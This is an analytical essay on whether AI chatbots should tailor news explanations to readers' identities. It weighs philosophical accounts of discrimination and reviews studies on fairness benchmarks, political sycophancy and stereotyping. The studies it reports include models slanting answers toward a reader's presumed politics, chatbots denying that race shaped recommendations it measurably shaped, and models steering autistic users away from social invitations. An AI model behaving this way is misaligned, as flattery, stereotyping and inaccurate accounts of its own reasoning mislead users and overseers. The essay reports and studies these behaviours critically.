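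Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge also scored higher on CtxtAware, but not on DiffAware.

The researchers also tried four "debiasing" prompts on three of the larger models. One of them read, "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on the normative benchmarks. The asylum benchmark was an exception, possibly because the prompts led models to grant asylum to one group instead of refusing both. With these prompts, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that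 urged models to recognise group differences raised DiffAware on the normative benchmarks but generally lowered CtxtAware. A blanket instruction in either direction seems to reduce one kind of mistake but increase another.

This is good evidence that a model can look fair on standard tests because it ignores differences that matter, but it is weaker evidence about news. The groups appear in the questions, and the model isn't told that the person asking belongs to either of them. All the questions are multiple choice, and half of the benchmarks are specific to the United States. The normative benchmarks also rest on contested values, so a model could score badly on affirmative action because its answers oppose the policy. Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer other values and advise against averaging the eight results.

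The scores can also depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that across 22 combinations of prompts, the DiffAware score of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, ranged from 0.015 to 0.444 on the benchmark of offensive phrases.

Newer work suggests that models may be better at recognizing group differences than their answers show. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models default to equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences matter and what to do about them. They had models first decide whether group membership should affect the answer, then use that decision in answering. They tested this two-step method on the four normative benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared it with four simpler prompting methods.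 It gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

That result is only for DiffAware, a score that a model can raise just by drawing more distinctions. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer. Still, a chatbot could use the same two steps on the news, by deciding whether being a pensioner changes what the jobs report means before writing about pensions.

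### What people say they want

Lucy and colleagues asked 491 people in the United States about the short replies that email and chat programs suggest. Each person saw a message and two possible replies, chose which they would use, and explained whether suggestions should adapt to a feature of the message. Five case studies varied names, words for parents, countries, features of African American English, and informal typing such as "HellIllpppp".

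Judges who favoured adaptation thought it would make replies more natural. They wanted suggestions to follow social norms, so that a reply to "Dad" would not sound like one to a colleague. Some worried that a phrase acceptable in one country might be rude in another. Others wanted replies to match the tone of the message or include useful local information, such as a mention of the pyramids to someone visiting Egypt.

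Judges who favoured invariance often thought adaptation was unnecessary, since people could add a personal touch themselves. Some preferred standard grammar and spelling because they considered it safer. Others doubted that AI could adapt properly, although one admitted that it would be useful if it could. Many feared false assumptions, since a name doesn't show how someone grew up, and a person from a country may not feel they belong there. Even a correct guess could seem "creepy" if the system had inferred it from indirect clues.

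The judges were more willing to have replies adapt to writing style than to names. Dialect divided them most, with similar shares saying that replies should "never" and "always" adapt to it. The 14 judges who spoke African American English were 21.6 percent more likely than the others to accept adaptation to dialect at least sometimes. Lucy and colleagues suggest that people who don't need adaptation themselves may not see a problem with replies that stay the same. But the 41 judges who used informal typing in their own messages were 26.8 percent less likely to want replies that always adapted to it. These groups are small and the two results point in different directions, so they don't establish that people generally want adaptation to their own group.

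The judges also disagreed about what good adaptation looks like. One thought it might be bad to be too informal with a father, while another thought slang was fine within a family. Opinions varied widely on a reply that proposed meeting someone from abroad at a bar, and they didn't always match the country's attitude to alcohol. One judge thought Serbia was cold, perhaps confusing it with Siberia.

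The judges' stated views did not always match their choices. Some said that names reveal gender less clearly than words like "Mom" do. But judges preferred replies with the stereotypical pronoun about as often for Michael and Jennifer (41.1 percent) as for parents (43.9 percent). A chatbot that learned only from such choices might make assumptions that some of the same judges reject when asked.

The study predates current chatbots and did not concern news. The judges were choosing words they would send as their own, so some were probably thinking about how they wanted to sound rather than which facts they would want to read. The reasons they gave probably apply to news better than the percentages do.

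### The problem of false assumptions

The main objection to adaptation is that it becomes guesswork about people. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* warns that implicit personalisation can reduce individuals to "feature vectors", or lists of traits. Among the speech models that Ambilduke and colleagues tested, those that personalised more by gender also tended to stereotype more. Stating the speaker's gender improved personalisation but also increased stereotyping. A developer who asks for more adaptation, such as sentences on pensions, may therefore also get more stereotyping, such as paragraphs on interest-free banking.

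Adapters can reply that a model should rely on what the reader has said. If the pensioner writes that she lives on her state pension, the model doesn't have to guess that the pay figure matters to her. *Alignment by Stereotyping* offers some support for this. It found that models stereotyped less when details about a person were spread across a conversation than when they came as a compact set of labels, though the conversation only partly reversed the effect. It also explains that a model can match a group's average views while being wrong about every individual in it, so a good average is not enough.

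The model can also avoid assuming facts it hasn't been given. Judges in Lucy and colleagues' study suggested reusing the names and pronouns already in a message. Wang and colleagues mention software that translates a genderless Turkish sentence as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and lets the user choose. For the jobs report, the model could write a sentence that is correct for any reader, such as "If you receive a state pension, the pay figure will affect your next increase."

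But then every reader could get the same sentence, and people who want the same answer for everyone would have little to object to. The disagreement would be mostly about length and order. An answer with a line for everyone the report affects, including pensioners, students and civil servants, would be long, and few people would finish it. A system that adapts its answers would give the pensioner her line first and perhaps leave out the others.

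Finally, readers can have control over tailoring. Some judges proposed settings for personal details, including a menu for choosing pronouns. A news chatbot could let people switch tailoring off, or show the general answer beside the tailored one. This would help only if readers knew their answers were being tailored and the model followed their choice. Ambilduke and colleagues found that speech models do not reliably distinguish requests for personalisation from cases where gender or age should make no difference.

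These safeguards work well for the pensioner, because her pension is a fact about her circumstances and the report changes it. They work less well for the conservative if he has told the chatbot his politics and left tailoring on. The model can attribute the slow hiring to taxes and leave out the rise in unemployment without making any false assumption about him.

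## The case for allowing only differences that have a good reason

The conditional view holds that a model may answer two readers differently only for a reason that fits the case. On this view, neither sameness nor difference is fair in itself. Developers who apply invariance without exception can fail the pensioner, and those who always adapt can fail the conservative.

Lawyers have long argued about which reasons are good enough, mostly in disputes over jobs and schools, and philosophers have taken up the question more recently. The legal scholar Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, points out that people draw distinctions all the time and that many of them are benign. A minimum driving age of 16 treats people differently by age, and few object. Identical treatment, on the other hand, can be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes an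 employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. The rule is the same for all, but it costs many more women than men their jobs. It would be easier to defend in a fire department where the work really required that height. (The formal rule that similar people deserve similar treatment doesn't settle such cases, because it leaves open which similarities count.)

A good reason also has to do more than benefit whoever draws the distinction. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a restaurant owner won't hire people of a certain race because his customers are racist. Race then affects his profits, but his refusal still seems discriminatory. Similarly, conservative readers might come back more often to a chatbot that leaves out figures they dislike. The company would then have a commercial reason to omit the rise in unemployment, but not one it could offer to those readers.

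### What makes unequal treatment wrong

Understanding what makes some reasons bad helps identify the good ones. Hellman, Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson each explain this differently. None of them developed their account for news answers, so the verdicts below on the jobs report are extrapolations.

In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans any of the people it affects. Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, later required both that the act express denigration and that whoever does it have power over the person. What an act expresses depends on its social context. Firing a woman because she is a woman repeats a message that women have long heard at work, while firing someone for the number of syllables in her surname has no such history.

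On this account, it matters what an answer conveys about the reader, and the same wording can demean one reader and not another. If the model explains to the pensioner, unasked, what a percentage is, the answer suggests that old people are slow. The same explanation would probably not insult the student. In a harsher example from Wang and colleagues, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one.

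Hellman also argues that intentions are irrelevant to whether a distinction is wrong. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen because a director can judge players by their sex without intending to. Hellman's account is therefore easy to apply to software, because nobody has to establish intent.

The power condition is harder to apply. A chatbot chooses what its readers see, but they can stop using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that one person can demean another without having power over them, as when a male student keeps a female classmate out of a study group. A bigger limitation for news is that much framing demeans nobody. Mentioning taxes to one reader and interest rates to another insults neither, so this account applies to condescension but not to much of the slant that worries defenders of invariance.

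The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Private Discrimination* that discrimination is bad because of its consequences. He defines it as treating someone worse than others because they belong to a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. Groups based on religion or sex qualify, but those based on eye colour don't. The harm is worse when the victim loses more, was already badly off, or deserved better. He doesn't say how much weight each factor should have, but missing a benefit worth 500 a year would clearly count for more for a pensioner with no savings than for an equally deserving banker.

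Under this account, a frame is wrong if it harms readers, for example by keeping them from a job they would otherwise have found. The harm can also be stigma, which can spread from one member of a group to others who never saw the answer. A model can be right to make more effort for some readers than for others, so it might give a poor student more job advice than it gives a rich one.

A wrong that harms nobody is difficult for any harm account to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who fires a woman out of sexism. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his motive, and other women are no worse off. Many people would still say that he wronged her. One reply is that he acted permissibly but showed a bad character. That reply is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no character to criticise, though its developer could still be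 at fault.

Critics also doubt that harm accounts can justify blaming anyone for damage that builds up over thousands of small acts, because each person's share makes almost no difference. This objection is much weaker for chatbots, because one company's model may write millions of answers, which makes the company responsible for the whole pattern.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson asks what it means to say that discrimination fails to treat people as individuals, a complaint the US Supreme Court often makes about racial classifications. He answers that people are individuals, in the sense that matters morally, because they shape their own lives through their choices. Under what he calls the character condition, anyone who judges a person should therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices when it is relevant and reasonably available. A further condition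 is that predictions about people should leave room for them to choose differently in future.

Suppose the conservative has told the chatbot that he works in a ministry, and it then presents the loss of 12,000 government posts as good news for a conservative. It has used his political label and ignored the career he chose, though he mentioned both and his career is a better guide to what the cuts mean for him.

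Eidelson thinks that respecting people as individuals may require knowing which groups they belong to. For example, university teachers are more likely to respond to white men who want a mentor than to others who want one. An admissions committee that treats having a mentor as a sign of initiative will therefore overrate white men unless it takes race and sex into account.

Eidelson's account is hard to apply to software, because views based on disrespect usually locate the wrong in someone's beliefs or deliberations, and it is doubtful that a language model has either. Still, a person can check from the outside whether an answer took account of what the reader had disclosed. The character condition therefore works as a design standard, even if it no longer explains the wrong in quite the way Eidelson intended.

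It is unlikely that any one of these accounts covers every case. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, finds that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases but do less well with others, including discrimination by algorithms. He calls the prospects for a single explanation "bleak". The philosopher Sophia Moreau, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, accepts several wrongs. One is the loss of deliberative freedom, which is the freedom to make decisions without constantly having to consider one of your traits as a drawback. Repeated paragraphs on interest-free banking could cause this loss for the Muslim reader by suggesting that her religion is the main thing about her.

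### When a true average wrongs a person

Many tailored answers rely on a generalisation that is true of the group, but its accuracy does not by itself make the answers fair. Starr (2023) writes in *Statistical Discrimination* that the US Supreme Court has "emphatically and repeatedly" refused to let statistics about groups justify otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals. She adds that such discrimination is still common. In many fields of medicine, for example, diagnostic formulas that include race make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms.

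The news example is milder but has the same structure. Students in the invented country may well be more likely than other adults to work in restaurants. But if a student has told the chatbot that she works in a hospital laboratory, an answer about restaurant jobs applies a true average to someone it doesn't fit. It also ignores a job that she chose and mentioned. Under the character condition, the model would have treated her badly even if 95 percent of students worked in restaurants.

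Eidelson thinks racial inferences become disrespectful when they lead us to neglect other relevant evidence about a person, and that the Court goes too far in treating them as disrespectful in themselves. If the model's only information about its reader is that she is a student, it can make a cautious guess without insulting her.

Individual treatment isn't always better either. Lippert-Rasmussen gives the example of prison guards who temporarily separate prisoners by race during a race riot, which he doesn't consider wrong. He also points out that someone who estimates individual traits badly may do worse than someone who relies on group membership. Chatbots with memory could easily misjudge individuals in this way. A woman of 40 might get the pensioner's version of the news for months because she once asked about pensions on behalf of her mother. People also sometimes want to be treated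 as members of a group, as when a religious minority asks for food prepared according to its rules.

For a harm account, much depends on whether the guess adds something to the answer or replaces something. Let p be the share of the group that the extra sentence helps, B the benefit to each of them, and C the cost to everyone else in the group. The average gain is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Suppose a sentence about restaurant jobs helps three in ten students and saves each of them an hour of searching. The other seven lose ten seconds reading it. The average gain is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 1/6, or nearly 18 minutes. But if the sentence replaces one about hospital hiring that would have saved the other seven half an hour each, the result is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 30, a loss of 3 minutes. The same true average supports the first answer and counts against the second. (The figures are invented, and Lippert-Rasmussen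 would give more weight to students who are worse off.)

### Five tests

Since no single account settles every case, a developer or reader needs several questions to ask about a difference between two answers:

1. Does the difference track material impact on this reader?
2. Did the reader ask for it?
3. Does the factual core stay the same?
4. Would the difference be acceptable if both groups saw the two answers side by side?
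5. Does the reader know that the model tailored the answer?

Only two reasons can support a difference in explanation, a material impact on the reader and a request from her. A reader who doesn't hear how an event affects her may lose money or miss a chance, which is the kind of harm the harm account describes. The impact has to be on this particular reader, so what she has said about herself takes priority over the average for her group. A request matters because it is the reader's own choice, and overruling it without good cause treats her as unable to decide what she wants to know. But a request justifies only the difference she asked for, so asking for simpler language doesn't justify giving her a different list of causes.

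A good reason to explain the news differently to different groups doesn't justify giving them different core facts. Someone who lacks basic facts can't judge the rest of the answer or take part in an argument about it. Withholding a figure from conservatives is also disrespectful, because it treats them as unable to cope with the information.

The side-by-side test is closest to Hellman's concern with what a distinction expresses. Seeing the two answers together can reveal condescension that neither shows alone. The standard should be whether a reader in either group would still have a reasonable objection after hearing why the answers differ. It can't be that nobody complains, because some people will complain about anything, and a majority may tolerate an insult to a minority.

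Disclosure lets a reader ask what the model left out, though it doesn't turn a bad reason into a good one.

A difference is justified if material impact or a request supports it and it passes the other three tests. Minor differences in manner need less justification, and a difference of one sentence in length should need none.

### Four pairs of answers

In each of these invented pairs, two people ask the same kind of question about the jobs report:

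| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the report mean for me? | To a woman who has said that she lives on her state pension: "Employers added 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. You said you live on your pension. It rises with average pay, which is up 3.6 percent." | To a student who has said that she wants café work: "Employers added 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. You said you want café work this summer. Restaurants are cutting staff, so apply early." |
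| I'm a nurse looking for work. Who is hiring? | To a nurse who has given no other details: "Employers added 40,000 jobs, mostly in hospitals and care homes. Unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent." | To a nurse who once asked about Ramadan: "Employers added only 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. Muslim women often prefer part-time work near home, so try your local shops." |
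| What was in the report? | To a student: "Employers added 40,000 jobs, about the crowd at a music festival. Unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent." | To a pensioner: "Employers added 40,000 jobs, about the crowd at a flower show. Unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent." |
| What should I make of the report, given my values? | To a conservative: "Employers added 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. Many conservatives would welcome the loss of 12,000 government posts and see weak hiring as a reason to cut taxes." | To a progressive: "Employers added 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. Many progressives would regret the loss of 12,000 government posts and see weak hiring as a reason for more public spending." |

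The tests give these results:

| Pair | Material impact | Request | Same core | Side by side | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension and café work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two nurses | No | No | No | No | No |
| Festival and flower show | No | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Two sets of values | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

The answers about the pension and café work are clearly justified. Each woman asked what the report meant for her, and the model used what she had said about herself. She can also see from the words "you said" why the answer includes that particular fact. Neither woman would have reason to mind seeing the other's answer.

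The answer the second nurse received is clearly harmful. She asked who was hiring, so any adequate answer had to mention hospitals. Because hers didn't, she may spend weeks applying to shops, which are cutting staff. The answer is wrong on all three accounts. It demeans her by suggesting that she isn't serious about her profession, it wastes her time and may lose her a job, and it relies on a stereotype instead of the training she had just mentioned. Even if the claim about Muslim women were true on average, it would not justify the answer.

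The festival and flower show comparisons are harmless but unjustified. Nobody asked for them, and nothing in the report depends on whether a reader likes festivals or flowers. Lippert-Rasmussen's account gives little reason to object, while Eidelson's supports a mild complaint on behalf of a pensioner who goes to festivals. Lucy and colleagues warn that assumptions about identity can reduce people's ability to define themselves. A long run of such guesses might do that, though a single one is hardly worth a complaint. But a developer would lose nothing by giving both readers the same comparison.

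The pair of answers based on values is disputed. Both readers asked for them, and both answers include the basic figures. Material impact doesn't justify the difference, because losing a government post hurts a conservative as much as a progressive. Some people would see no more harm in this difference than in two newspaper columns about the same facts. Others would object that each reader gets an argument for what they already believed and never hears the opposing argument, which is close to sycophancy even though they requested it. The model's guess about a reader's values may also be wrong, since a conservative may care more about family or religion than about taxes.

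Eidelson's account is the most favourable to this pair of answers, since people partly choose their political outlook, though the model should use what the reader has actually said about theirs. On Hellman's account, the answers are fine as long as neither belittles its reader or the people who lost their jobs. On Lippert-Rasmussen's, it would depend on the effects of such answers over time, including on people who never read them. Adding a sentence to each answer on how the other side sees the report would meet much of the objection. Readers would get slightly more than they asked for, but that seems a minor drawback.

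### When the tests conflict

The tests would not rank in the same order under all three accounts. Under Hellman's account, the side-by-side test matters most. The factual core comes next, because denying one group the basic facts can suggest that its members matter less. Material impact helps show that a difference has an innocent meaning. A request counts for less, since an answer can be demeaning even if someone asked for it, and disclosure counts least.

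On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, material impact and the factual core come first because they most directly affect how well off people are. The side-by-side test matters because it helps detect stigma. Requests and disclosure are useful mainly because they help people get the information they need.

On Eidelson's account, the reader's request comes first, and material impact, judged from her own details, comes second. Disclosure and the factual core, which help her make her own decisions, come next. Other people's reactions to the two answers come last, though he accepts that respect depends partly on social conventions.

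These rankings matter when a reader's request conflicts with the factual core. Suppose the conservative writes, "Tell me about the jobs report, but skip the unemployment figure. I'm sick of it." Refusing would override his authority over what he reads, but complying would leave him less informed when he votes, and his vote affects other people. A reasonable compromise is to omit a figure he names, but never to assume from his politics that he wants it omitted. Explicit instructions have a similar role in OpenAI's rules on objectivity.

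The conflict is easier to resolve when the pensioner asks only what was in the report. She hasn't asked for a sentence about her pension, but it would reflect how the news materially affects her. All three accounts would allow the model to add it, because it is useful and quick to read, and it doesn't belittle anyone. Adding a relevant fact unasked is much easier to defend than removing one.

Disclosing the reason for a difference can also make an answer look worse. If the second nurse reads that the model suggested shops because she is a Muslim, she may find the explanation more insulting than the suggestion. The company should still disclose its reason, and if it would be embarrassed to do so, it should remove the difference.

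### Objections from both sides

People who favour adaptation can object that a developer has to justify each difference, while a uniform answer seems to need no justification. But the conditional view requires a good reason for sameness too. The height rule was the same for everyone and still needed a reason. If the standard account of every jobs report ends with share prices, the developer should be able to explain why. In practice, though, people are more likely to notice two answers that differ than one answer that suits only some of its readers.

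Both sides can object that the tests require judgements that developers should not make for the public. Developers would have to decide what belongs in the factual core and which effects are large enough to mention, such as whether the rise in unemployment materially affects a pensioner whose son is looking for work. Lucy and colleagues describe "good" and "fair" as essentially contested, meaning that people define them in several ways that sometimes conflict. Companies have no authority to settle such disputes for their users.

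A defender of the tests can reply that developers already make such judgements, even when they give everyone the same answer. Wang and colleagues argue that people should openly assess and justify a model's stance on whether groups differ in such cases, rather than leave it implicit. The tests help with this because a developer can publish the rule that state pensions follow average pay, and anyone can check it. It is harder to publish a convincing reason for naming taxes before interest rates. The tests make a company's choices easier to dispute, but they don't give the company the right to make those choices, or determine who should apply the tests.

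Defenders of invariance also object that the tests still permit a divided public record. The pensioner's and the student's answers both passed every test, but the pensioner never learned that restaurants were cutting staff, and the student never learned about pensions. After a year of such answers, they might have quite different ideas of how the economy is doing, even though no one misled them.

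Readers who get different explanations still share the factual core, and they could open a general version of the answer if the chatbot offered one. Few probably would, since chatbot users seldom click through to the original news sources. A better way to give readers common ground is to enlarge the core where the public has to decide something together. For a question about a reader's own pension, two figures may be enough. For a question asked just before an election about why hiring slowed, the core should also include the main rival explanations, so that the conservative reads about interest rates and the student reads about taxes. This makes answers longer and leaves people to argue about which explanations to include. It is also a large concession to invariance on political news, where the case for a common account is strongest.

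## Do models respond to what the news means for a reader, or to a stereotype?

All three positions depend partly on why a model's answers vary. The model may tell the student about restaurants because the cuts threaten her income, a material impact that even a defender of invariance might accept as a reason to vary the answer, or because it relies on a stereotype that students wait tables. Both explanations can produce the same sentence, so a single answer can't show which is right. Researchers need cases in which the two would lead to different answers.

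A reader's political label is a poor guide to how an event affects them, so if a model's answers still change with the label, material impact is very unlikely to be the reason.

### What a political identity does to an answer

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how much a reader's political identity changes a model's comments on the news. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and to turn each into a short event with evidence for both the left and the right. In one event, breaking up a technology giant leads to 40 percent more start-ups but raises the price of cloud services by 18 percent.

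The reader belonged to one of nine groups from the Pew Research Center's 2021 classification of American political attitudes, which runs from the Progressive Left to the Faith and Flag Conservatives. Thirteen models gave an opinion on the events under four conditions:

| | Reader gives no opinion | Reader argues for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's identity unknown | Event only (the baseline) | Event and opinion |
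| Reader's identity known | Event and identity | Event, identity and opinion |

A panel of three models scored how far each answer leaned, from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right, and the researchers subtracted the baseline score. (On a sample of 100 answers, the panel's scores correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings.)

The reader's identity alone moved all 13 models towards the side that the reader's group usually takes. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved furthest, by up to 9 points to the right for conservative groups and 7 points to the left for progressive ones. This fits what Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found with short biographies, where ideology mattered more than race, gender, age or education.

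A stated opinion without an identity also moved most models, but the models that responded most to one cue tended to respond least to the other. The table shows the distance between a model's shift to the right and its shift to the left. A negative number means that the model moved away from the reader's opinion:

| Model | Identity alone | Opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
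| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, the two rankings correlated at −0.76, where −1 would mean one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Kimi-K2.5 would therefore score well on a test that only checked whether models agree with what users say, but that test would not measure how strongly the model responds to a label. With 13 models, the exact order is uncertain, but the difference between Kimi-K2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B is too large to ignore.

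Fu and colleagues describe the response to identity as stereotyping in a narrow sense. The reader has given no opinion, so the model has to infer one from her group before it can move towards that opinion.

When readers gave both an identity and an opinion, nearly every model shifted in the direction of the opinion. The combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, well below the sum of the shifts when each was given alone. But when a reader from the Committed Conservatives group argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still shifted to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Those models seem to have responded to her group rather than to the opinion she had given. Under Eidelson's character condition, that would be a clear failure to treat her as an individual.

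One problem with this last result is that GPT-4.1, which wrote the opinions in each group's voice, did not always argue for the side it was assigned. In one published example, an opinion meant to lean right, written in the voice of an Outsider Left reader, ends by asking for paid leave to become "a right, not a favor". If some of the left-leaning opinions written for conservatives likewise ended up arguing for the right, the models may partly have been following the opinions after all. Fu and colleagues report a human check of these texts for invented facts and fit with the group, but not for which side each text took.

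The panel also flagged answers that treated one position as the only defensible one, and answers that left out one side's facts:

| What the model knew | Only one position defensible | One side's facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Event only | 18% | 9% |
| Event and identity | 30% | 20% |
| Event and opinion | 38% | 28% |
| All three | 49% | 39% |

Identity raised both rates by about three fifths as much as opinion did. Fu and colleagues infer that slant caused by identity is harder to detect, because the answer leans to one side but often still looks balanced. An account of the jobs report that mentions both taxes and interest rates but is mostly about taxes might not trigger either flag. The effect of identity varied widely between models. Identity alone raised the first rate from 28 to 64 percent for Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it slightly in all five policy areas for Llama 3.3 70B.

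The way the models learned the reader's identity limits what these results show. Each model received a paragraph about the group's typical views and habits. For Faith and Flag Conservatives, it mentioned strong support for Donald Trump and a reliance on Fox News. The instructions also told the model that it was writing an analysis for this user, and that it must not mention the user's social category. A model could easily take that as an order to write for the group without admitting it. The study is therefore good evidence of what could happen when a company attaches a profile to each user, and weaker evidence about a reader who mentions his politics in passing. (In a small check on 30 events, one model still responded to the profile when it arrived in the user's message instead of the system's instructions.)

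The profiles also included age and region, which can affect what an event means for someone. But the panel measured only whether answers leaned left or right. If a model had been adjusting its answers to how the news materially affected each reader, they probably would not have shifted 9 points on that scale.

### Guesses from indirect cues

Many readers never state their group, and a model can still guess it. The 2024 study by Kantharuban and colleagues is useful here because it compared chatbots' recommendations with US government data on who attends each university and who lives in each neighbourhood. Across 120,000 requests, the researchers calculated what share of people in the recommended places belonged to the user's own race. They also asked the chatbots whether race had played a part. These are the average shares for Black users:

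| | Chatbot acknowledged race | Chatbot did not | No cue in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, GPT-4o | 28.3% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Neighbourhoods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |

The figures in the middle column were higher than those on the right for every chatbot tested, though often by only a point or two for universities. If the denials in the middle column were accurate, the two columns should match. With indirect cues, the chatbots acknowledged the influence of race at most 7.7 percent of the time.

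A high share of Black residents doesn't prove that a recommendation relied on a stereotype, since some users want to live near people of their own background. The descriptions of the places are more revealing. Some requests differed only in dialect, with the same worries about cost and similar grades. Even so, the answers to Black users put more emphasis on part-time work, and those to Hispanic users on lenient admissions. For neighbourhoods, users gave the same transport needs, but Black users read more about subways and buses, Hispanic users about bike lanes and Asian users about cars. The users' stated circumstances can't explain these differences because they were the same. (The researchers picked out the words that most distinguished the groups, so the examples show the kind of difference better than its size.)

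The chatbots in that study are old, but newer work suggests that the final answer still doesn't reliably show what the model considered. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer a programming question. The models mentioned the user's nationality 21.6 percentage points less often in their answers than in their reasoning. A model may consider a user's nationality and then rightly set it aside, so the omission isn't always concealment.

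In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) looked inside three small models for a guess about the user's group. They built 14,000 conversations in which a user asked one of the models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mentioned things associated with a particular group, such as miso soup, while others mentioned bread or water. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity.

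In conversations full of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time, but the guess did appear in responses to indirect requests. After one such conversation, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

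Stating an identity helped, but not always. When men and women stated their gender but mentioned interests associated with another, the probe for Llama assigned them the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the stated identity could correct such mistakes. Pushing it towards "no information" worked badly, and answers to indirect questions named the stereotyped group even more often. Developers may therefore not be able to simply turn off a model's guesses about identity.

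However, a model's internal guess about a reader doesn't necessarily change its answers about the news. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a person's entire demographic identity hardly changed a small model's predictions of that person's opinions. The small changes generally brought the predictions no closer to the right group's real survey answers than to another group's. Ambilduke and colleagues found a similar mismatch in speech models, where information about age pushed answers towards those suited to a child, largely regardless of the speaker's age. So some of the variation in answers reflects neither how the news affects the reader nor an accurate stereotype.

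### Whether the reader asked for it

Defenders of adaptation reasonably reply that in much of this evidence the model did what the reader asked, so it is unfair to call the result stereotyping. Someone who writes "I am a Muslim, how does this affect me?" has chosen to mention her religion and has asked about herself. People usually mention things they think are relevant, so it would be odd for an answer to ignore her religion.

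The best evidence on this question comes from advice to autistic people. Some of them tell chatbots about their autism because they hope for more personal answers. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models "Should I do A or B?" questions, with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and collected 345,000 responses. When asked whether to accept a social invitation, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining 74.4 percent of the time if the user mentioned autism and 15.5 percent if not. Across the six models, mentioning autism made that advice about 2.4 times as likely. It also made most of the models more likely to advise against going on a date or trying something new.

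The researchers showed examples to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would keep people from the company they needed. One objected that the model "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Eleven people are too few to show how common each reaction is, but their disagreement shows that users who disclose the same thing may want different answers.

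A reader can therefore ask for tailoring without accepting every assumption a model makes about her group. When the Muslim reader asks how the jobs report affects her, an honest answer may be that her religion makes no difference. If the model brings up interest-free banking instead, it is guessing what interests her rather than explaining how the report affects her.

The reply also implies that models should treat similar disclosures alike. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. It compared answers to mental health questions from users who said they were LGBTQIA+, users who said they were straight, and users who said neither. Models often mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity in their answers and sometimes added stereotypes, but they generally treated a straight identity as irrelevant. The practical recommendations changed less than the framing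 around them. If mentioning an identity is a request for tailoring, the straight users made the same request. A defender could answer that being gay is more often relevant to someone's mental health than being straight, because of the hostility that gay people can face. That may justify some of the extra context, but not the stereotypes.

### Why "I am Y" is ambiguous

It is hard to test this reply with prompts such as "I am Y, how does this affect me?", because Y suggests both the reader's circumstances and what she may believe or enjoy. A researcher who replaces "student" with "pensioner" changes all of these at once, and the question lets the model use any of them. If the answer changes, the researcher can't tell which one caused it.

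The prompt also concerns one person but describes only her group. A model can ask for details or write conditional sentences, but if it has to give a direct answer, it has to rely mostly on what is typical of students. Even a careful answer will then sound somewhat like a stereotype.

Researchers could separate these influences by changing the question as well as the label:

| Prompt | What it can show |
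|---|---|
| "What was in the jobs report?" | The account that a reader gets without a label |
| "I'm a student. What was in the jobs report?" | Whether the label changes the account when the reader hasn't clearly asked for tailoring |
| "How does the jobs report affect me?" | How the model handles a personal question without a label |
| "I'm a student. How does the jobs report affect me?" | Requested tailoring, possibly mixed with stereotypes |
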